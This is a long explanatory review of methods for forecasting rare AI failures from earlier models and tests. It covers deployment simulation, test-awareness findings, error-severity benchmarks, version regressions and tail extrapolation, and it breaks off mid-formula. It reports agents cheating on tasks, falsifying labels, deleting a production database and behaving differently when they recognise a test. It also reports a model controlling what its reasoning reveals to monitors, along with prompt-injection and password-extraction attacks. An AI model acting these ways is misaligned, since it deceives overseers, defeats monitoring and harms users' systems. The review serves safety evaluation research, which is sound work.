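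The last row of the table is from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It used 1,810 *prompt injection* attacks, collected from public competitions, which hide harmful instructions in material that the agent will read. Because an outside company ran the attacks, the result depends less on OpenAI's choices. A forecast of Astra's rate based on Sol's would still have been wrong by a factor of three.

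Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of such results, shows that closely related models can differ almost as much. In November 2026, on a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, according to reports dated six days apart. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whose reports share a date, cheated in 0.8% and 1.1%. Each pair is from the same generation, so these are not comparisons between a model and its successor, but they suggest that a developer may not have a single "previous rate" to forecast from. Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, and the rates in individual scenarios may differ widely.

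### When a model recognises the test

Tests also differ from real use in ways a model can detect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whether conversations it had produced came from tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

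A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, for mentions of a possible alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% to 26.8% of conversations in two groups of alignment tests. A low failure rate on those tests may therefore reflect behaviour that is unusual in real use.

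Replaying real chats removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, but this is less certain for agents. In the simulation of Codex tasks, the model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. Suspicion stated in the reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though a model might also recognise a test without writing it down.

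Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long the model could reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The fall in falsified labels from 36% to 0.17% comes from Apollo's tests, so the same caution applies to it.

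Many of the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought. Williams and colleagues count a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there, which the news site Transformer calls a worrying combination. If the number of flags falls from one release to the next, the model may have behaved better, or its reasoning may have revealed less. The problem is probably smaller for severe actions such as deleting data, since OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can recognise many of those from the action alone.

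### What outsiders can check

OpenAI studied its own models, using its own graders and conversations that outsiders can't see. So Williams and colleagues tested whether an outsider could run a similar study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 of the WildChat conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, and without it the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside tester could therefore roughly estimate how common a tracked failure will be, even from old conversations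 with much weaker models, but this has been shown only for chats with OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's own sample is also limited to ChatGPT users who let the company use their data. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use of the models through other companies' software. It would not have included an agent like the one at PocketOS, which ran inside another company's coding tool. People who plan to misuse a model may also prefer the kinds of access that the sample excludes.

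### Failures below one in 200,000

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown failure mode takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They based their threshold of 0.003% on this assumption, because a failure mode at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and would have only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

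The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. They add that even this may not be enough for failures that come from new abilities or tools.

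## Whether a model's small errors predict its severe ones

Williams and colleagues sorted chat failures by kind but not by severity, so their data can't show whether models that make more small errors also make more severe ones. A researcher can test this by giving many models the same questions and grading the severity of every error, as Wang (2026) did in *ERRORQUAKE* with 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

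The questions were factual and covered eight subjects, including law, history and finance. Other language models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4, in half-point steps. A wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer whose central claim is wrong scores 3, and an invented court case presented as real scores 4.

### The slope of the tail

Wang describes each model's errors with the Gutenberg–Richter law, a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

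log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

Here *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. The constant *a* reflects how many errors the model makes, and the slope *b* how quickly they become rarer as severity rises. With a slope of 1, errors become ten times rarer for each extra point of severity. With a slope of 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a low slope means a heavier tail. Wang estimates the slope from the errors at or above a cutoff *c*:

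*b* = 0.434 / (average severity − *c* + 0.25)

The 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of e, and the 0.25 allows for the half-point steps. For each model, Wang chooses the cutoff that makes the formula fit best.

The main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of the questions wrong but have slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. At those slopes, DeepSeek's errors should become 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity, and Ministral's 13 times rarer. Wang concludes that models with the same error rate can differ greatly in how often they make severe errors.

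However, the published counts for this pair don't show DeepSeek making more severe errors:

| Severity of error | DeepSeek-V3.2, per million questions | Ministral-14B, per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

Each model's rate for severity 3 or more is based on 17 errors. The slopes differ mainly because Wang fitted DeepSeek's from a cutoff of 0.5 and Ministral's from 2.5, so DeepSeek's slope mostly describes trivial errors. Using 2.5 for both gives slopes of about 0.93 and 1.12, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few errors.

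Other pairs support Wang's claim better. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B got 61% and 59% of the questions wrong, but Llama made three times as many errors of severity 3 or more. Wang found 58 pairs with similar error rates but significantly different numbers of such errors. The judges may account for some of these differences, since they scored 15% to 55% of moderate errors too harshly, depending on the model.

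In the published figures for all 21 models, the rank correlation between the error rate and the rate of errors of severity 3 or more is −0.27, so models with fewer errors had, if anything, higher rates of severe ones. But this result depends on five small models whose scores look unreliable. Their error rates rose by 12 to 21 percentage points when Wang enlarged the benchmark, while no other model's changed by more than 4. For one of the five, Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers had scores from two judges. Without these five models, the correlation is +0.60. I trust the second figure more, although it comes from excluding models after seeing the data. If it is right, a model's error rate helps predict its rank on severe errors, but the rates of severe errors still differ by a factor of three.

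### From easy questions to hard ones

Wang also tested a forecast directly, with criteria registered in advance. The questions came in five tiers of difficulty. Wang fitted each model's slope to its errors in the two easiest tiers, then used that slope to predict how many errors of severity 3 or more the model would make in the two hardest.

The forecast failed both of Wang's criteria. The rank correlation between predicted and observed counts was 0.44, below the required 0.75. Only four of the 21 models (19%) had counts within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction, and the requirement was 65%. The forecast was too low for the other 17. Lowering the threshold for a severe error to 2.5 raised the rank correlation to 0.64, but then only one model's count was within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction.

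Wang attributes the failure to a "level shift". Suppose a model makes 100 errors of severity 1 or more on easy questions, and one of severity 3 or more. On hard questions, those counts might be 300 and three. The slope is the same, but a forecaster who has seen only the easy questions doesn't know that both counts have tripled. In Wang's data, the average slope was 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, which fits this explanation.

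The assumption that a model keeps the same slope fits individual models less well than it fits the averages. The difference between a model's two slopes had a standard deviation of 0.22, and over two points of severity, a slope error of that size changes the predicted count by a factor of about 2.8. Some of that variation is probably noise from fitting slopes to few errors, but the averages alone can't show that each model keeps its slope. If Wang is right, a forecaster could improve the prediction by also counting small errors on the hard questions, which the registered test did not try.

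### How far to trust the benchmark

*ERRORQUAKE* is a preprint by a single author, and several of its results depend on choices in the analysis. Agreement between two judges scoring the same answer was low (0.37, where 1 is perfect), and it was moderate (0.55) for the average of two scores. In a check on 100 answers, the judges caught every error that a human rated 3 or more, but the human agreed with only 22% of the judges' ratings of 3 or more.

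The results also change with the cutoff and the scale. Wang reports that larger models have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope among models that use all their parameters for every answer. With a fixed cutoff of 1.5, the correlation reverses to +0.84. Merging the nine severity levels into five preserves almost none of the models' ranking by slope, which fails another registered check. The results also narrowly failed a check that corrected for harsh judges, in which the rankings correlated at 0.847 and Wang had required more than 0.85.

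Wang says that human ratings confirm the main findings. Wang also reports that 85 pairs of models with similar error rates have clearly different slopes on human scores, compared with 31 pairs on model judges' scores. But the appendix Wang cites for the human scoring contains only results from model judges. In another appendix, Wang says the human check covered three models, too few to confirm the trend with size, while the main text reports human ratings for 15.

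Even the number of questions is unclear. Wang says there are 10,000, but eight subjects with five tiers of 100 questions each make 4,000. The 4,000 figure probably describes an earlier version of the benchmark, and some of the published tables still use it.

In Wang's study, severe errors seem to differ in kind from mild ones. Three raters classified 519 answers by cause. Failures to recall a fact made up 71% of the mildest errors and 14% of the most severe, while fabrications rose from none to 39%. Part of this pattern follows from the definition of the severity scale, which reserves its two highest scores for fabrication. The finding resembles the objection to Heinrich's ratio that severe injuries have different causes from minor ones.

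Separate evidence from medical advice suggests that severe errors can differ in kind from small ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 consultation tasks, using 12,747 expert ratings of possible treatments and other steps. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, even though such tools score well on tests of medical knowledge. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a test only for false statements would miss.

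*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring the severity of agents' failures separately from properties such as robustness to changed conditions. *ERRORQUAKE* shows why this would help, but its "severe" errors are fairly common. DeepSeek-V3.2 made an error of severity 3 or higher on about one in 235 questions. A forecast that fails for errors this common gives little reason to expect that it would work for failures that occur once in 10 million.

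### Which errors survive an update

Wang's data include a few new versions of the same model. In the main table, DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 have slopes of 0.94 and 0.60, but the slopes differ by only 0.006 when both have the same cutoff. V3.1 made 20 errors of severity 3 or more, and V3.2 made 17. The overall pattern of errors can therefore stay much the same after an update.

The individual errors may still change. In *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), two pairs of models answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Cacioli then used a method from clinical psychology that separates real changes in a patient from measurement error.

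Qwen 3 did reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, for a net accuracy gain of only 2.8 percentage points. The other 72% of questions showed no reliable change, mostly because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Among the questions that did change, the typical shift was nine answers out of ten. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli reports no reliable change on 79% of questions, though other counts in the same paper imply about 70%.

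Some of the change between versions is regression toward the mean, since accuracy can only fall on a question that the old model always answered correctly. But Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, which regression alone would not explain. Testing each question only once also hides much of the change. In the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it did show were not reliable. A developer who compares two versions by asking each question once could therefore miss many of the faults that an update introduces.

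Researchers call a correct answer that becomes wrong after an update a *negative flip*. In 2021, Yan and colleagues studied negative flips in image recognition, and Xie and colleagues studied them in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly more accurate than the old one. Users of commercial models had also seen large reversals. For example, Cacioli recalls that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

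In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether the old model's behaviour can show which answers will break, using six updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their measures was the old model's confidence, which they compared across random pairs of one answer that broke and one that did not. On a general knowledge test, the old model had been less confident about the answer that broke in 74% to 84% of pairs for the five updates between models of similar strength. On a small programming test, the figure was 44% to 64%, not much better than chance.

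The programming tests are closest to what agents do, but they contain few examples. On the smaller one, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu also compared the old and new models' probabilities for the same text. This comparison helped more often with code and hard mathematics, but no measure worked best everywhere. The comparison also requires running the new model, so it does not forecast failures from the old record alone.

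Broad types of error seem to persist more than individual errors. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a study that sorted the errors of 83 models into the same hierarchy of categories, and another that found very similar types of failure across ten reasoning models. This is partly because a broad category such as "wrong reasoning" will fit almost any model. *ProbeLLM* (2026) compared OpenAI models and found 16 clusters of failures in GPT-3.5 and five in GPT-5.2, while the average error rate on the paper's difficult questions fell from 75% to 29%. Some weaknesses disappeared, but others persisted through several generations.

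The mix of faults can also shift as developers fix the obvious ones. According to *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), crashes made up 60% of the problems that users reported with the original Qwen model. Incorrect behaviour rose from 21% of reports with that model to 40% with Qwen 2.5, where it was almost as common as crashes. These are shares of user reports, not failure rates. But a user who had prepared for crashes based on the old model's record would have been less ready for output that was wrong without warning.

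### Errors that different models share

The errors of other companies' models are also evidence about a new model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

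Models from the same company or built on the same design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different makers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error.

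Shared errors make old records more useful for choosing tests, since a question that misled several good models is worth putting to the next one. But the rates of 60% and 42% cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often the new model will fail. The errors are also wrong answers to exam questions, and it is unknown whether models share rare, harmful actions to the same degree.

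Shared errors also affect measured error rates. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own counted as correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. Wang gave the judges a reference answer, which should limit this effect. A developer that uses its current model to grade the next one without a reference answer may undercount the errors the two models share.

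### The "hot mess" study

Errors also differ in whether the same model repeats them. Suppose two agents each fail on 10% of runs across 100 tasks. One always fails on the same ten tasks, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any task. After one pass, their error rates look the same. On a second pass, the first agent repeats all ten failures, but only about one of the second agent's failures is a repeat.

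Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured this difference in several language models. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from variance. They measured it on science and general knowledge tests, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question.

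Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but this does not fully explain the pattern. Among answers to the same question, the half with longer reasoning was less consistent than the half with shorter reasoning, although its accuracy was similar. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisier.

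Results from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) fit this pattern. The study varied the numbers in simple mathematics problems and found that models failed repeatedly on particular values. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for instance, kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

If a model's errors are consistent, a developer can use the record of them to identify which inputs to fix or block. If the errors are scattered, the record may still predict how many there will be, but it won't reliably predict where they will occur, and one success on a task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database each time it does a particular task, a tester who runs the task once has a 99% chance of not seeing the failure. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 300 clean runs of that task to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 1%.

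Comparing several attempts makes scattered errors easier to correct. Averaging the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impossible for agents, whose actions may be irreversible. For example, averaging several runs cannot restore a database that an agent deleted in one of them.

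The study did not grade severity, so its prediction that future AI failures will often resemble industrial accidents goes beyond what it measured. Two posts on the forum LessWrong also criticise its measure of incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning, since a model that errs once in a million answers, always at random, would count as highly incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that he expects simple measurements to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. The technical definition seems useful to me for forecasting errors because it measures whether an observed failure is likely to recur on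 the same input.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that Hägele and colleagues can only study tasks with a known correct answer, because they need one to measure bias. The same objection applies to benchmarks generally. In real use, a model's answers may be consistent and pass every standard check while gradually moving away from the truth, which Kinne calls "epistemic drift". Any update could cause this, and a test based on old answers might not detect it.

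Kinne gives no example of a language model drifting in this way. The article's closest evidence concerns nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical trials were over-represented. Those devices had qualified by resembling ones already approved, much as a new model may qualify by matching its predecessor's scores.

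## Extrapolating from the riskiest test inputs

A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so one harmless answer is weak evidence that the input is safe. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test input is to cause a failure, then extrapolate from the riskiest inputs.

Their forecast covers one model as it receives more inputs of the same kind. It uses no information about earlier models and does not predict how a new model will behave. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists nine recent studies that adapt rare-event methods to language models and describes only theirs as extrapolating to extreme outcomes.

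### From 1,000 inputs to a million

The method has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs, say 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
2. For each input, estimate the *elicitation probability* *p*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Rank the inputs by score. The riskiest of 1,000 counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 input, the second riskiest as 2 in 1,000, and so on. This share of inputs with at least a given score is the survival probability *S*.
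5. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores.
6. Set *S* to 1/*n*, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability. The result is the elicitation probability to expect from the riskiest of *n* inputs.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 input has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 input has one of 0.001. The line through these two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4 and gives the last three rows of the table.

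| Rarity of the input | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | −1.07 | 0.05 |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 inputs once, they would most likely have seen no failures and so had no evidence of an input that fails one time in 20.

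The line also gives the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. In the example, about one input in a million is above 0.05. Jones and colleagues call this share the *behaviour frequency*. They also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of *n* inputs once. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single input is very dangerous. In the example, the riskiest 1,000 of a million inputs would cause about three failures on average, so the chance of at least one is about 95%.

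The straight line is based on extreme value theory. The largest values of many distributions approach one of three standard forms, and in one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln *S* falls along a straight line at high scores. This is the curve for large financial losses with ξ = 0. Jones and colleagues can't prove that a model's scores take this form, but they suggest an analogy with training, where a model's error falls as a power law with more computation. Searching more inputs for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln *p* for the riskiest input might fall in the same way. In the example, it falls by a quarter for every tenfold increase in inputs.

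Small errors in measuring the riskiest test inputs can cause much larger errors in the forecast. If the 1-in-1,000 input had an elicitation probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the one-in-a-million input would be 0.15. If the probability were 0.0005, the forecast would be 0.014. A fourfold difference in one measurement therefore changes the forecast about tenfold. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts still depend on which inputs happen to be in the test.

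Measuring such small probabilities also takes a lot of computation. An input with an elicitation probability of 0.0001 produces one failure in 10,000 answers on average. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability directly from the model's probabilities for each word. This takes a single pass through the model but leaves out other answers that give the same information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query with less computation and uses the estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries.

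### How close the forecasts came

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give dangerous chemical or biological information on 19 topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 inputs meant to elicit the information. The researchers measured how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both responded. They used 100 to 1,000 inputs as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to simulate deployment, then compared each forecast with the true maximum among the deployment inputs.

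For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test inputs and so extrapolates from typical inputs as well as the riskiest ones. The table converts each method's average error into a factor, so an error of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using the log-normal method |
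|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst input | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of inputs above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst instructions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

Forecasts for the worst misuse input were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error in the table covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 inputs to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

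The method using the ten highest scores underestimated the worst input 34% of the time, while the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Increasing the test from 100 inputs to 1,000 cut the ten-score method's typical error by a factor of almost five, but hardly changed the log-normal method's error.

Underestimates matter even more for the behaviour frequency. Putting the risk of the worst inputs moderately too low can make an input above the threshold seem thousands of times rarer than it is. For this measure, the researchers made forecasts only when the test gave no sign that such inputs were common enough to appear. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the typical error from a factor of 6 to about 2.4. A developer with that many test sets would do better to combine them into one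 large test.

A smaller experiment by Jones and colleagues came closer to what users see. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 inputs per topic and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of the dangerous information. They left out topics on which the model already failed often. Forecasts for the worst input were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that no later input would be worse than the worst test input. A developer would most want a warning when no test input has an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later one does, and the forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of those cases.

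In the experiments on misaligned choices, which involved no attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Before each question it received one of about 100,000 sets of instructions, which made it an assistant in a field such as sales or medicine. Forecasts extrapolated from the riskiest test inputs were off by an average of 5 percentage points for the worst instructions, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When none of the instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than the other, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer needs a forecast. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

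Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely. The deployments in all these experiments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, because the researchers needed to know the true answer to check each forecast. They expect the method to work at larger scales. In forecasts from 1,000 misuse inputs, the error did not clearly rise as deployments grew from 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. But a forecast from 1,000 inputs to a billion would extend the line over six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the method over that range.

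### Why the forecast tends to be too high

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies a source of forecast error that would remain even if the scores followed a straight line perfectly. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test inputs as a 1-in-1,000 input, but it might be a 1-in-300 input or a 1-in-5,000 one. On a logarithmic scale, the riskiest test input is on average rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line overestimates the risk from even rarer inputs.

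Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the size of this bias. If the line in the worked example were exactly right, the true value for one input in 100,000 would be 0.02, but forecasts from tests of 1,000 inputs would centre on about 0.05.

The results of Jones and colleagues fit this explanation. Their misuse forecasts were too low much less than half the time, and their forecasts for individual questions about misaligned choices were too low only 24% of the time. A developer could remove the average bias by assigning slightly different rarities to the top inputs, though individual forecasts would still scatter. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that the bias is not a reliable safety margin, because its size changes with the size of the test and the shape of the tail. A developer who wants a margin can add one to an accurate forecast.

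The forecast will also be wrong if scores curve away from the line beyond the test data. It will be too low if they rise faster than the line and too high if they level off. Taleb and the extreme value statisticians disagree about the same problem with financial losses, but an AI developer can check for curvature by running more inputs.

### A group of inputs that the test missed

The forecast can badly underestimate the risk when the test contains no examples of a rare, risky group of inputs. Suppose one input in 20,000 belongs to such a group, perhaps inputs in an unusual dialect, and the model fails on these inputs half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 95% chance of containing none of them. A deployment with 100,000 inputs would contain five on average, and they would cause two or three failures if the model answered each once.

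A tester who knew only the common inputs could draw the same line as in the worked example and forecast a worst case of 0.02, when the true worst case is 0.5. All ten points could lie exactly on the line, so a good fit would not reveal the problem. The tester would need about 60,000 inputs, more than half of the deployment, to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group. Even then, the forecast could be wrong, because a single such input can change the fitted line greatly.

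A better curve would not help. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores. Jones and colleagues' experiments were probably not a hard test of this problem, because nearly all the misuse inputs for a given topic came from one model following one set of instructions and so were probably more alike than real users' requests.

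Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried the method on real WildChat conversations marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast for the worst input was too low for all of them. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

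This is the best evidence that the problem occurs outside constructed examples. However, an offensive first word is a mild failure, and all the prompts came from one dataset. The result may also depend on the size of the test. A separate analysis of a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model used 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 later ones, and its forecasts were about right or slightly too high on average.

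### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line describes it better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

Adjusting a model can make its failures more predictable by making them more likely. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's normal behaviour.

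They tested this in two settings. In a password game, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret. Each test had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891. About one prompt in 300 was an especially strong attack, so most deployments contained at least one, but most tests contained none. In a gridworld, an agent had to reach a goal on a simple simulated grid without stepping on traps, which appeared in 0.15% of the layouts. Each test had 96 layouts and each deployment had 1,920. The risk score was how far the agent fell short of the best possible result.

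The table shows the factor by which each treatment reduced the squared forecast error on passwords and layouts held out of training. *Calibration* means correcting the forecast with a formula fitted to earlier errors, without changing the model.

| Treatment | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | under 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk | under 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, with calibration | under 6 | 26 |
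| Training for predictability | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictability, with calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, training for predictability reduced the forecast's typical error from a factor of nearly 60 to less than 2. It also lowered the highest chance of a leak about as much as training to reduce risk did. In the gridworld, it improved the forecast no more than ordinary training did until the researchers added calibration, although it improved the agent's worst result more than ordinary training did.

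A model trained on a risk score might also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. The password game scored only the first word or word fragment of each reply, so a model could get a low score and still leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of Qwen3 before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

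Real prompts were harder. In the first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts, training ruined the model's ordinary replies. A gentler version of the training kept those replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts, but it reduced the squared error by a factor of only about three.

The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. A more basic limitation is that the training inputs have to include the risky group. They added the strong attacks and trap layouts to the training inputs themselves, and tested the trained models only on new examples of the same kinds. A developer who already has examples of a risky group can test the model on them directly. Training for predictability could still save work if the developer needs many later forecasts from small tests, which is the use Schwarzer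 and Niekum have in mind. The training gives no assurance about a risky group that nobody has thought of.

### When the users or the model change

Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when deployment inputs differ from test inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in the password game by drawing the tests only from the mildest type of prompt and the deployments from the other types. Before any training, this increased the typical forecast error from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of about 5,000. They also proved that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't rule out this problem by showing that test inputs closely resemble real ones on average.

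Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment to make the method less vulnerable to such changes. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and estimate how much longer the model could run before the risk became too high. This would detect a gradual change in use, but a single input from a new group could cause harm before the forecast was updated.

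A new model's risk on each input may differ from the old model's, so the developer has to estimate every elicitation probability again, but can reuse the old inputs, as deployment simulation does. The developer also has to specify the failure in advance, and the forecast doesn't estimate how much harm that failure would do.

For agents, these measurements would be expensive. A developer who wanted to forecast deletions like the one at PocketOS could take 1,000 realistic tasks, run each many times in a safe copy of the system, and record how often the agent deleted the database. If the chance of a deletion were 1 in 10,000 in every task, the developer would need 10 million runs to see an average of one deletion per task.

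## Sampling methods that make rare failures common enough to count

An agent that deletes a database in one task in a million will pass almost any test of randomly chosen tasks. *Importance sampling* means testing the agent mostly on tasks that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the result for that choice. Unlike extrapolation from the riskiest test inputs, this makes failures common enough to count.

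### Weighting the failures

Suppose an input *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real use and *Q*(*x*) in the test. Each trial then gets the weight *w* = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). If *c* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from *n* trials is

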